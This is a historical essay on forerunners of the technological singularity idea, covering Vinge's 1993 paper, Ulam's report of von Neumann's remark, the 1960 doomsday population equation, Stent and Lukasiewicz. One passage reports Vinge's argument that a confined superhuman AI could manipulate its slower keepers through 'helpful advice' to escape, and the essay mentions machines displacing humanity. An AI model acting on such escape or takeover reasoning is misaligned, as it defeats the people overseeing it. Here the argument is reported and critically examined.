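# Precursors of the technological singularity idea, 1958 to 1983

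## What Vinge's 1993 essay claimed and which earlier sources it named

The technological singularity is the point at which technology creates minds smarter than humans and we can no longer predict the future. The name comes from Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, who made the full case for it in a paper for a NASA symposium in March 1993. Vinge cited several people who had published parts of the idea from 1958 onwards, but there were others he did not cite.

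Vinge earned his doctorate in mathematics at the University of California, San Diego, in 1971. He began teaching mathematics at San Diego State University the next year and later moved to computer science, according to the New York Times obituary in Artdaily's *Vernor Vinge innovative science fiction novelist dies at 79*. His first published story had appeared in 1965. He wrote hard science fiction, which tries to stay consistent with known science and plausible engineering, and his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) shared a Hugo Award, as The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor* records. He published a short version of the singularity idea in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, so Locus' obituary, *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024), is ten years late in crediting the 1993 paper with introducing it.

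A volunteer group at NASA's Lewis Research Center in Cleveland organised the symposium, VISION-21, because it wanted a place to discuss ideas too undeveloped for a normal project proposal. According to the agency's catalogue entry, NASA's *Vision 21* (1993), the purpose was to think about the science that space exploration would need over the next thousand years. The organisers wanted keynote speakers who had made their mark in two fields, according to the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), and Schilling (1992), in *Announcement and CFP*, billed Vinge as "Mathematician and science fiction writer". Vinge told the audience that the human era had perhaps thirty years left.

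### The argument of the paper

Vinge (1993) claimed in the abstract of *The Coming Technological Singularity* that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that shortly after that "the human era will be ended". He described four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Engineers might build computers that are awake and smarter than people. A large computer network, together with its users, might wake up as a single mind smarter than any person. A person might become so closely connected to a computer that they count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

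Vinge took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence. This reason is weaker than it seems, because by his own account the first three routes all depend on better computer hardware, so a stall there would set back all three. He based his dates on hardware too, assuming that performance would keep climbing as steadily as it had for decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making this sort of claim for thirty years, so Vinge gave a specific range, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

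Vinge described a workshop that Thinking Machines Corporation, a maker of supercomputers, held in August 1992, where participants disagreed about how far hardware was from matching the human brain. Most expected it to take ten to forty years, which gives 2002 to 2032, almost exactly Vinge's window. One minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally assume, in which case the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computer power doubles every two years, the smaller gap closes in about twenty years and the larger one in about sixty-six. Vinge thought that if the larger figure was right, engineers might fail to automate the design work that better hardware requires. Hardware performance would then level off in the early 2000s, and there might never be a singularity.

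Vinge also recognized that fast hardware is useless without the right program. He expected developing the software to take many false starts, so he expected machine minds only after hardware had become well more powerful than the brain. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he half-jokingly expressed this worry as a rule that the most a software system can achieve grows with the logarithm of its hardware's power. Under that rule, each doubling of hardware power adds the same amount to what the software can do, so exponential progress in hardware produces only linear progress in software.

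The second half of the argument concerns what happens after the first superhuman mind exists. Vinge had no trend to extrapolate here, so he reasoned from evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, while humans can simulate possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations faster still would open an equally wide gap between themselves and humans. They could also design more intelligent machines, each on a shorter time scale than the last. The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't show how fast this would happen. Vinge admitted that he had "only analogies to point to" for the weeks after the event.

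Vinge was firmer in doubting that people could control superhuman machines. He argued that every advance in automation brings a competitive advantage, so a government that forbids one only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He also didn't believe that people could safely lock a superhuman mind away and use its answers. He asked readers to imagine themselves as the prisoner, with keepers who think a million times more slowly. Five years of the prisoner's planning would pass in under three minutes for the keepers, and sooner or later some piece of "helpful advice" would set the prisoner free. This is a good argument against careless confinement, but it assumes that the machine wants to get out, which Vinge did not argue for.

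Much of the essay is about intelligence amplification, Vinge's term for raising human intelligence, for example by linking a brain to a computer. He thought this would be much easier than building a mind from nothing, and guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He had also hoped that amplification would be safer, but he thought amplified humans would carry millions of years of evolved aggression with them, and by the end of the essay he was sure only that it gave people more options.

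### Four claims under one word

Vinge explained in the 2005 talk why he chose the word "singularity". In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regular property breaks down. The graph of |x|, for example, is smooth everywhere except at zero, where it has a corner, though nothing becomes infinite there. In physics, a singularity is a place where the rules change and what lies beyond is harder to know. These analogies are loose enough to fit quite different statements about the future, and people came to use the word for at least four.

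The acceleration claim is that technical change keeps getting faster, as it would if one overhaul of industry took a century, the next thirty years and the one after that ten. The self-improvement claim is that a clever enough machine will design a cleverer one, which will do the same in turn. For example, a program that is better at programming than the people who wrote it would write its own improved successor. The unpredictability claim is that people cannot foresee what happens once smarter minds exist. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), illustrated it with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you can predict only if you play at its level. The displacement claim is that machines will take over humanity's leading place. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave a mild version on the VISION-21 panel that NASA transcribed, imagining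 companies that automate every job from the president's to those on the factory floor and pay taxes to support a retired human race.

People who hold one of these claims often hold all four, but each could be true without the others. Technical change could accelerate for a long time, for example, if human engineers kept getting better tools but never built a machine that thinks. The engineers would stay in charge, and forecasting would get easier if the acceleration followed a smooth curve. Vinge considered this possibility but did not count it as his singularity. He wrote that superhuman minds were "the essence" of the singularity, and that without them there would only be a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed.

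Self-improvement can also happen slowly. Suppose each machine designs a successor that is 10 percent more capable, but each design job takes twice as long as the one before: one year, then two, then four. The chain never ends, but after ten generations, 1,023 years have passed and the latest machine is only about 2.6 times as capable as the first. At that pace, people could inspect every design and remain able to switch the machines off. The speed of growth depends on the returns to improvement, and Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found that in models of the time even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* also distinguishes self-improvement from runaway progress, in more detail. It says that AI systems might improve their own software without the loop being powerful enough to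 produce runaway progress, unless AI also improves chip technology or takes over chip production.

A single person is enough to create unpredictability. If a biological accident produced one child far more intelligent than any genius on record, nobody could foresee what she would work out. But if she had no wish to make further minds and no power over anybody, the rest of technology would continue at its old pace, under the control of the same people.

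Machines only as able as an average manager or clerk, but much cheaper and easy to copy, could displace people from most jobs and then from most decisions. This could happen without invention speeding up, and economists could see it coming for decades.

Yudkowsky pointed out that some of the claims conflict when stated strongly. He sorted singularity talk into three schools that roughly match acceleration, unpredictability and self-improvement. Anyone who extends today's curves to say what computers will do in 2099 has to deny that smarter minds make the future unknowable, and also that such minds would push progress off the old curve. He complained that people mashed the schools into "Singularity paste". The *models of singularity extended abstract* (2011) makes finer distinctions, with at least five meanings, including the bare emergence of superintelligence. Yudkowsky's three schools leave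 out displacement, the claim behind Vinge's subtitle, *How to Survive in the Post-Human Era*.

Vinge's paper contains all four, and they are hard to reconcile. He called the singularity a point where "our models must be discarded", but he also predicted a fair amount about what would follow, including minds that copy and merge parts of themselves over very fast networks. He urged people to set the initial conditions well, but if nothing about the outcome were foreseeable, there would be no reason to prefer one set of initial conditions to another. By 2005 he had adopted the milder claim that what comes after is "less knowable/predictable than before", which is easier to defend and allows for planning.

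### The precursors on Vinge's list

The 1993 paper ends with thirty annotated sources. For the 1950s, Vinge cited the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's 1958 tribute to his colleague John von Neumann, and for the 1960s, a 1965 article by the British statistician I. J. Good. To show the idea spreading from the sixties to the eighties, he cited his own story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), a book by the Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén, his own *Omni* piece, and Greg Bear's story "Blood Music" (1983). The list also includes Poul Anderson's story "Kings Who Die" (1962), the biologist Gunther Stent's *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969) and Vinge's novella "True Names" (1981). It has no entry for the Polish writer Stanislaw Lem or for any AI researcher's forecast from the 1970s.

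Vinge rearranged these sources for *Technological Singularity* (1993), the version in the winter issue of *Whole Earth Review*. He cited Ulam in note 1 and Good in note 2, and put the fiction and the *Omni* piece in a separate list at the end, not tied to any particular sentence. To a reader of the magazine, it therefore looks as if the idea passed from von Neumann through Good to Vinge.

It is uncertain whether the earlier sources named in Vinge's 1993 essay influenced him. The bibliography lists works he had found by 1993 but doesn't show when he found them. He may have read Ulam and Good as a young man and built on them, or he may have developed the idea through his own stories and looked for earlier versions of it afterwards. A text's earlier publication date doesn't establish influence, because it must also have reached him before he had the idea himself. His story "Bookworm, Run!" came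 out in March 1966, barely a year after Good's article, which leaves little time for the article to have influenced it. The answer could also differ by claim. For example, Vinge could have taken the idea of self-improvement from Good but arrived at unpredictability on his own.

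## Von Neumann's remark as Ulam reported it in 1958

The earliest statement of the idea that Vinge quoted is a sentence about a conversation, in Stanislaw Ulam's tribute to his friend John von Neumann. Von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician who founded game theory and did much to design the first modern computers, died in Washington on February 8, 1957, aged 53. The American Mathematical Society asked Ulam, a Polish mathematician who had been his friend for 25 years, to write about him for its *Bulletin*. Ulam first came to the United States in 1935 at von Neumann's invitation, and the two later worked together on nuclear weapons at Los Alamos.

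On December 30, 1957, Ulam sent a draft to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, who now directed the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where von Neumann had worked. Ulam explained that he had written in haste to meet a deadline, and asked what he should omit or add. Oppenheimer answered on January 9 that he "would not change a word". The institute's archive has the draft and their letters (Oppenheimer and Ulam 1958). The editors received the article on February 8, 1958, exactly a year after von Neumann's death, and it appeared in a memorial collection edited by Oxtoby, Pettis and Price (1958).

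In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it was making to human life. This progress, he wrote, seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life as people knew it could not go on. Ulam kept this sentence word for word from his draft, although he revised the lines around it. Just before it, for example, von Neumann admires other people's "powers of divination" in the draft and their "powers of intuition" in print.

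### Whose word was "singularity"?

The sentence about the singularity appears in a paragraph on the value of pure science. Von Neumann knew that mathematicians judge their work partly by its beauty, and he worried that civilization might stop caring about abstract achievements. Ulam quoted him directly as saying that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". The singularity sentence comes next, and the following paragraph turns to von Neumann's sense of humour. The passage does not mention thinking machines. In context, the remark reads like a larger version of the same worry, that people might lose interest in abstract science and that the whole way of life that made room for such interests might end too.

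Ulam did not put the singularity sentence in quotation marks, date the conversation, or say who said what. The sentence may report von Neumann's own idea, summarize the whole conversation, or express an idea the two men reached together.

Some of the wording looks like Ulam's. He used "history of the race" again later in the tribute, in his own voice, and in *Adventures of a mathematician*, Ulam (1991) marvelled that a few scribbles on a blackboard could change "the course of human affairs", which echoes "human affairs" in the 1958 sentence. But these phrases are common, and other evidence points to von Neumann. Directly after the sentence, Ulam wrote that von Neumann liked to comment on historical and social events "with a mathematician's formulation", and calling an upheaval in history an essential singularity is that kind of joke. Ulam made such jokes too, describing his friend as walking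 in small steps "with considerable random acceleration", so the word "singularity" could have come from either man.

Some later writers have treated Ulam's paraphrase as von Neumann's own wording. Vinge wrote in 1993 that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity", though the word may be Ulam's. Smith points out in *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes* that the magazine presented the sentence as von Neumann's own words from 1958, a year after his death. *Forbes* left out the opening words about a conversation, so a reader cannot tell that the sentence is a paraphrase.

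### Poles and essential singularities

Ulam was writing for mathematicians, who would have recognized "essential singularity" as a term from complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers. A complex number has the form x + iy, where i is the square root of −1, and corresponds to a point on a plane. Harvey Mudd College (2019) divides isolated singularities, single points where an otherwise smooth function breaks down, into three kinds. At a removable singularity, the function approaches a finite value, and assigning it that value at the point removes the singularity. At a pole, the size of the function goes to infinity. An essential singularity is any other isolated singularity.

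The function 1/z has a pole at zero. At a distance of 0.1 from zero its size is 10, at a distance of 0.01 its size is 100, and this holds from every direction. A pole is also easy to tame: multiply 1/z by z and you get 1 everywhere. The function e^(1/z) has an essential singularity at zero, and there the direction matters a great deal:

| z | 1/z | e^(1/z) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | about 22,000 |
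| 0.01 | 100 | about 2.7 × 10^43 |
| −0.1 | −10 | about 0.000045 |
| −0.01 | −100 | about 3.7 × 10^−44 |
| 0.1i | −10i | about −0.84 + 0.54i |
| 0.01i | −100i | about 0.86 + 0.51i |

The function grows without bound when approached from the right and tends to zero from the left. Along the imaginary axis its absolute value is always exactly 1, and its values move around a circle faster and faster without settling, so it has no limit, finite or infinite.

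In any disc around zero, however small, e^(1/z) takes every value except 0 infinitely many times. For example, it equals 5 whenever 1/z = ln 5 + 2πik, where k can be any whole number. Each k gives a different z, and large values of k put z as close to zero as you like. Written out, the function is 1 + 1/z + 1/(2z²) + 1/(6z³) and so on, and *Laurent series and singularities* explains that the singularity is essential because there are infinitely many negative powers. Multiplying by a power of z doesn't remove the singularity, since z³, for instance, clears only the first few negative powers and leaves infinitely many.

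Most popular pictures of the technological singularity show what mathematicians call a pole, where a curve rises to infinity at some date, as in the growth equations of the 1960s. Near an essential singularity, by contrast, a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite. Taken strictly, then, Ulam's term has more to do with the claim of unpredictability than with speed.

The strict reading has a problem, because history approaches any date from one side only. As z approaches zero through the negative numbers, e^(1/z) flattens out towards 0, with no sign of the enormous values just past zero. In Ulam's sentence, accelerating progress is the sign that a singularity is near, and that looks much more like the behaviour of a function near a pole. He may simply have meant "essential" in its everyday sense of "fundamental", so the adjective is weak evidence for the strict reading.

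### Forecasting as analytic continuation

On the next page of the tribute, Ulam used another term from complex analysis. Von Neumann knew ancient history in extraordinary detail, down to the anecdotes in Gibbon's *Decline and Fall*, and Ulam thought this knowledge shaped von Neumann's view of the future through "a sort of analytic continuation". In the draft, Ulam had used the synonym "analytic prolongation".

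Analytic continuation works because the functions of complex analysis are so rigid that knowing one exactly on a short stretch lets you, in principle, work out its values elsewhere. The tool for this is a power series, an endless sum that reproduces the function around a chosen centre. For the natural logarithm centred at z = 1, the series is (z − 1) − (z − 1)²/2 + (z − 1)³/3 and so on. At z = 1.5 the terms shrink quickly and add up to the right answer, about 0.405. At z = 3 the terms are 2, −2, 2.67, −4 and keep growing in size, so the sum is useless there, even though the logarithm of 3 exists and is about 1.1.

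The obstacle is on the other side of the centre, at zero, where the logarithm falls to minus infinity. University of Toronto (2020) notes that the series in this example therefore works only within a distance of 1 from its centre. Oregon State University's *Convergence of Power Series* gives the general rule that the circle in which a series works extends to the nearest point where the function breaks down. To get further, you can pick a new centre inside the old circle and start again. A series centred on 1.9 works out to a distance of 1.9, so it reaches 3. Extending a function through a chain of overlapping circles like this is called analytic continuation.

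No chain of circles can pass through a singularity, but on a plane it can often go round one. Brilliant's *Analytical continuation* notes that the two routes round may give different results. Continuing the logarithm from 1 to −1 gives πi if the path runs above zero and −πi if it runs below. For e^(1/z) both routes give the same result, so a mathematician can find the function's values beyond its essential singularity by going round it. A forecaster can't do this, because time has only one dimension.

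This suggests that Ulam's two passages can be read together. Von Neumann predicted events by continuing the curve of history, and the singularity would be the point where this method stops working. Poundstone (2019), in *The doomsday calculation*, interprets the singularity in roughly this way, as an event that nobody could predict from anything before it, and adds that it might be another name for doomsday.

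This reading is only an interpretation, though an attractive one. Ulam did not connect the passages, and the one about forecasting concerns politics and war and does not mention technology. In print, "could not continue" and "analytic continuation" seem to echo each other, but the draft has "prolongation", so Ulam probably did not plan the echo. If he had wanted an exact mathematical image of a future closed to extrapolation, a better choice would have been what MathWorld calls a natural boundary, a line that some functions have and that no continuation can cross at any point.

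Ulam also reported that von Neumann's guesses about the politics that led to the Second World War, and about the fighting itself, were mostly right, but that after 1945 he wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely almost at once. Ulam suspected that von Neumann, perhaps under the influence of game theory, trusted too much in reason when he thought about historical events.

### What von Neumann published about technology

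Von Neumann set out his own views on accelerating technology in *Can We Survive Technology?*, published in *Fortune* in June 1955, when he was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission. He argued that the industrial revolution had made everything faster, but human reaction times and habits still determined how long most activities took. People had therefore used the extra speed to do larger things in the same time, over more and more territory. This had been safe while there was territory to expand into, but the activities had now reached the size of the planet. He wrote that existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900.

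Von Neumann expected the crisis to grow far worse by 1980. Nuclear reactions might make energy free within a few decades, and automatic control would spread through industry and planning. People would probably also begin to change the climate deliberately, for instance by spreading thin layers of coloured matter over ice fields so that they absorb sunlight and melt. He thought this would cost about as much as building a major industry such as the railways, and that it would tie the affairs of nations together more tightly than the threat of nuclear war had done.

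Von Neumann did not believe that anyone could stop this by banning the dangerous parts. He argued that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate, and that military secrecy lasts perhaps five years. A ban would have to hold worldwide, and whoever broke it would gain a military advantage. An authority strong enough to enforce it would already have solved the international problems that made the ban necessary. Vinge used the same point about competition in 1993 to argue against outlawing machine intelligence. Von Neumann concluded that "for progress there is no cure", and that safety could come only from a long series of small, sensible decisions.

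The essay states the acceleration claim explicitly. It also makes a mild form of the unpredictability claim, that the social effects of new technology are "not a priori predictable" and that most first guesses about them are wrong. Von Neumann based this on experience with earlier and smaller inventions, and his reasoning doesn't involve smarter minds. The machines in the essay do calculations and run factories. His argument is incompatible with machines that outthink people, because it depends on human reaction times setting the pace, a limit that Vinge expected machines to remove.

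In *Defense in Atomic War*, a short piece from about the same time, von Neumann estimated that the overall capacity of computing machines had nearly doubled every year since 1945, or grown about a thousandfold in a decade. He discussed using this capacity to calculate the paths of shells and missiles. Vinge later based his dates on the same kind of trend.

Vinge judged that von Neumann was "still thinking of normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect". Ulam's tribute supports this reading. According to Ulam, von Neumann thought nuclear energy would change society more than any other technology and have deeper effects than any earlier discovery. In the passage on von Neumann's theory of automata, Ulam wrote of the hope that mathematics would one day describe how organisms and nervous systems work, but he did not mention the singularity. Singularity Weblog's *John von Neumann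 and the Original Vision of the Technological Singularity* credits von Neumann with foreseeing a moment when technical change becomes so rapid that it permanently alters human life. That is a fair summary of the remark, but the remark does not mention the smarter-than-human minds that Vinge's singularity requires.

If anything, the essay is less drastic than Ulam's sentence. Von Neumann ended the essay by writing that humanity had been through similar tests and seemed to have an inborn ability to survive them, "after varying amounts of trouble".

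### A threshold of complexity

Von Neumann's work on automata, by which he meant machines and organisms that process information, is a better reason to count him as a precursor. In December 1949 he gave five lectures at the University of Illinois, which his colleague Arthur Burks later edited for *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966). In the fifth, he asked his audience to picture an automaton floating in a large container among loose parts of a dozen or so simple kinds, such as artificial neurons, rigid bars, muscles, and tools for joining and cutting. The automaton picks up parts and assembles them into other automata, and the question was whether it could build one as complicated as itself.

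Von Neumann pointed out two opposite answers, both seemingly obvious, to the question of whether an automaton can build something as complicated as itself. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes. An automaton that builds another must contain a full description of the product and rules for assembling it, so it seems each generation must be simpler than the last. But living things reproduce, and over the ages they have produced descendants far more elaborate than themselves.

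Von Neumann solved this problem by treating the description as a separate object, like a tape of instructions. One part of the automaton can build whatever a tape describes, and a second part can copy any tape. When the pair receives a tape that describes the pair itself, the first part builds a new pair and the second copies the tape for the new automaton. The machine never has to contain a description of a description, because it uses the same tape first as instructions and then as an object to copy. If the tape changes by accident, the offspring is different, and the change passes to later generations much as a mutation does.

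From this von Neumann concluded that automata below a critical size can make only simpler automata. Above that size, the process "can become explosive", with each automaton producing others that are "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself". He guessed that the threshold lay in the millions of parts. He also warned that this would stay vague until somebody properly defined complexity, which he had not done.

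The LessWrong writer lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, thought that von Neumann "came very close to articulating the idea of intelligence explosion" in this passage. Both ideas do have a threshold and a chain of ever more capable successors. But von Neumann's threshold is one of complexity, and a machine can cross it without being intelligent. Bacteria reproduce and evolve, so they are above it. Evolution took billions of years to get from there to human beings, which is hardly a sudden runaway.

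The successors also improve in different ways. In I. J. Good's argument, a machine uses its understanding of machine design to build a better designer. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, explains that von Neumann expected his automata to become more complex through evolution. His automaton copies its tape without understanding anything, and occasionally a copying error is useful.

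Von Neumann may not have used the word "explosive" himself. The recording of the lectures is lost and the typescript had gaps and unintelligible passages, so Burks used listeners' notes and in places substituted his own words. The idea of a threshold is von Neumann's, because he had already described it in a talk in Pasadena in September 1948, which he published with only slight editing as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. In the passage that lukeprog also quotes, he wrote that automata above the minimum level can "reproduce themselves, or even construct higher entities", but he did not call this explosive. That version was in print from 1951, while the one with "explosive" appeared only in 1966, a year after Good published his idea of an intelligence explosion.

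## Growth curves and predictions of an end to progress, 1960 to 1974

Ulam's sentence about ever faster progress contained no numbers. In November 1960, three researchers in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois, where von Neumann had lectured on automata, published an equation for the growth of the human population since the time of Christ. According to the equation, the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has passed. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) gives the population as about 8.3 billion.

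The equation expressed the claim that progress was accelerating in exact form, using population as the measure of progress. Before the end of the 1960s, the biologist Gunther Stent was arguing that progress was nearly over.

### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, gathered 24 estimates of world population from the past two thousand years and fitted this formula to them:

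N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the formula amounts to dividing 179 billion by the number of years left until late 2026. The estimates typically differ from the curve by about 7 percent.

Most population models of the time assumed that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his two colleagues accepted this for creatures that can only compete with each other, but people can communicate and form coalitions. In the terms of von Neumann's game theory, they imagined humanity gradually merging into a single player with nature as its opponent. They reasoned that a bigger coalition copes better with hazards, so the growth rate rises with the number of people. They also noted that technology had always kept pace with the number of mouths to feed, through several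 technical revolutions, and expected this to hold for at least three more generations. They therefore concluded that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but "be squeezed to death".

The exact day was a joke. It was the birthday of Heinz von Foerster, the physicist who led the work, and the fitted date had a margin of error of plus or minus five and a half years, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The press reported the date seriously, with headlines such as Science News' *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960).

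Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster did not believe in the doomsday and cared about how populations regulate themselves. The 1960 paper partly supports this reading, since it ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a sort of thermostat that would hold population steady by cutting the average family to just over two children. But the three researchers also made serious claims for their forecast. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Napoleon to within 30, and they to within about ten, because they had to extrapolate only 4 percent beyond their data.

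The 4 percent figure is misleading because it compares the 68 years from 1958 to 2026 with all the years since the birth of Christ. The researchers plotted their data on a logarithmic scale of the time left before doomsday. The step from 100 years left to 10 is as wide on that scale as the step from 10 to 1, so doomsday itself is infinitely far from the last data point.

### Why the curve reaches infinity

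In ordinary exponential growth, a population grows by a fixed percentage each year (dN/dt = aN). At 2 percent a year, it doubles about every 35 years. It can double only a finite number of times in any finite period, so it never becomes infinite.

Von Foerster and his colleagues made the growth rate rise with the population. If it rises in direct proportion, then dN/dt = cN², so growth is proportional to the square of the population. The easiest way to solve this is to look at 1/N, the reciprocal of the population. By the chain rule, 1/N changes at the rate −(1/N²) × dN/dt, and putting in cN² for dN/dt leaves just −c. So 1/N falls by the same amount every year:

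1/N = 1/N₀ − ct

where N₀ is the starting population and t is now the time since the start. A line that falls steadily must hit zero, and this one does so at t = 1/(cN₀). When 1/N is zero, N is infinite. Under exponential growth, 1/N shrinks by the same percentage every year instead, so it gets ever closer to zero without reaching it.

When growth is proportional to the square of the current size, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. In 1960, with 67 years left, the next doubling would take about 33 years, and the following ones about 17, 8 and 4. Infinitely many doublings fit into the 67 years.

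Growth proportional to any power of N above 1 reaches infinity at a finite date, but the date depends heavily on the power. Starting from the formula's 1960 growth rate of about 1.5 percent a year, growth proportional to N² reaches infinity in about 67 years, and growth proportional to N^1.1 takes about 670.

If the exponent in the fitted formula is rounded to 1, the curve has a pole in late 2026, not an essential singularity like the one in Ulam's sentence. The rounded formula gives nonsensical values for later dates, such as a population of minus 179 billion one year after doomsday.

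### How the fit broke

The formula did well for several decades and then failed completely. The table compares it with the United Nations' estimates.

| Year | Formula | Actual population | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 8 percent too low |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 12 percent too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | more than three times too high |

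Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the real population was still slightly ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway from the paper to doomsday. The curve overtook it about a year later. But *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) puts the visible divergence in the late 1970s. The two dates are compatible because the growth rate dropped below the formula's in the 1970s, while the total stayed close to the curve for about twenty more years. The formula implies a growth rate of 1.5 percent a year in 1960, 2.1 percent in 1980, 3.7 percent in 2000 and 14 percent in 2020. The real rate peaked at a little over 2 percent in the 1960s and is now under 1 percent.

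Around 1960, medicine and sanitation were rapidly cutting death rates while birth rates stayed high. Families then became smaller as fewer children died, more girls went to school and contraception spread. Nobody built the peoplo-stat, but the average number of children per woman fell from about five in 1960 to a little over two today, which is close to its target.

Researchers still disagree about how much of the formula to keep. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) confirms the pattern for earlier centuries, moves the singular date to 2030, and predicts that the population will peak that year instead of exploding. The United Nations doesn't expect the peak until the 2080s. *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by a general nonlinear dynamical model* (2025) treats von Foerster's curve, exponential growth and levelling off as special cases of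 one equation. Each case can fit a limited period but can't predict far beyond it.

There is also a mathematical reason to distrust the curve near the singular date it predicts. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the curve from a more general growth equation by assuming that the feedback from population to growth is weak. That assumption fails near the singular date because the population is so large.

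The paper anticipates Vinge only in its claim of acceleration; it does not discuss smarter minds. Vinge did not list it in 1993. Vinge (2005) did cite a later study by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette of finite-time singularities in population and economic data, but he described it as arriving at strangeness in the near future "from a very different direction".

### Stent's case for an end to progress

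Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist at Berkeley, agreed that progress had been speeding up for thousands of years. In *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), he argued that it would stop within decades, largely because it had succeeded. Dickerson and Delbruck, a chemist and a biologist at Caltech, laid out his reasoning in two reviews.

Stent's main reason for expecting progress to end was psychological. He thought progress depended on people with a strong desire to bend the outside world to their purposes, which he called the "will to power", after Nietzsche. In his view, hardship produces such people because they need control over events to survive. Progress makes life secure, and children who grow up in security acquire less of this drive. Stent thought the drive had begun to weaken in the nineteenth century, and he took the beatniks and hippies as a sign of how far it had declined.

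He also thought that the arts and sciences were running out of things to do. Artists had been dropping rules of style and composition for centuries and had none left to drop. In chemistry and biology, the deep problems were solved or soon would be. Physics had no natural end, but its experiments were becoming too expensive and its goals were increasingly unclear. Gödel's theorem had shown that mathematics had no end either, but the human brain might not have evolved the capacity for the mathematics to come. And once people had overcome hunger, cold and disease, further research would become less and less useful.

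Stent expected all this to lead to a golden age resembling an idealised Polynesia. A few remaining strivers would keep the machinery going, and everyone else would live in comfort without wanting to achieve anything.

Dickerson complained that Stent considered chemistry and biology finished because their subject matter was finite, but physics finished because its subject matter was infinite. He also pointed to the invention of farming, around 9000 BC. A hunter of that time might have warned that easy food would destroy the will to hunt and leave people idle. Some farmers probably did become idle, but the surplus also supported full-time craftsmen, and later cities and writing. This is a good answer to the claim that comfort kills ambition, but it is only one precedent, and it doesn't address the claim that a science can exhaust its subject. Delbruck, who had directed Caltech's phage group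 when Stent was a young researcher there, found the case for an upper limit persuasive, though he noticed how much Stent was generalizing from Berkeley.

Stent's forecast for biology soon looked wrong. Within four years of the book, biologists had learned to move genes from one organism to another, which opened up much new research. His general mechanism fit population growth better. Von Foerster and his colleagues had assumed that success would lead to further growth, but as parents became safer and richer, they chose to have fewer children.

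Vinge used Stent's book to describe what would happen without a singularity. He wrote that if computer hardware stopped improving, the result would probably look like a golden age and would also be "an end of progress". He then noted that Stent, on page 137, says the development of transhuman intelligence would be enough to break his projections.

The exception follows from the argument, because most of Stent's reasons concern human beings. A machine would not lose its drive because of a comfortable childhood, and evolution would not have set the size of its brain. But some of his reasons would still apply. Particle accelerators would be expensive for any mind, and if there is an end to chemistry, greater intelligence would only bring it sooner. Transhuman intelligence would therefore make Stent's forecast unreliable, but it would not guarantee endless progress.

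### Lukasiewicz and the ignorance explosion

Unlike Stent, who had worried that too little was left to discover, the Polish-Canadian engineer Julius Lukasiewicz worried about too much knowledge. He published the paper "The Ignorance Explosion" in 1974 and returned to the theme in *Ignorance Explosion* (1994), a book on modern technological society.

The idea behind the phrase is that the total stock of knowledge grows exponentially while one person's capacity to absorb it stays the same. *Complexity and Vulnerability*, a later work by another author, states the general result that each individual's share of knowledge keeps falling towards zero. Suppose knowledge doubles every fifteen years, and someone today can master 1 percent of it. Sixty years later, an equally able person can master about 0.06 percent. People are no less intelligent, but they depend more on things they don't understand.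 In 1964, Stanislaw Lem had already described science outgrowing its scientists.

This alone makes the future harder to foresee, even without superhuman minds. But Lukasiewicz also considered such minds. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, he used Good's term "ultraintelligent machine" and wrote that humanity might soon need one to survive, or that it might take over and make people redundant. He added that a "merely intelligent man" was unlikely to be able to predict its impact, although the temptation to speculate was irresistible.

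Lukasiewicz claimed that smarter minds would make the future unpredictable, as Vinge did nine years later in his *Omni* essay. He made the remark in passing and didn't build a theory on it. Vinge's 1993 bibliography also doesn't list him, so he is better described as a precursor than as an influence.

### Extrapolating to smarter minds

If Lukasiewicz was right, a growth curve can still help estimate when smarter minds might become possible. Vinge used hardware trends this way. Even this use is risky, because von Foerster's curve fitted two thousand years of data, yet the growth rate departed from it within twenty years.

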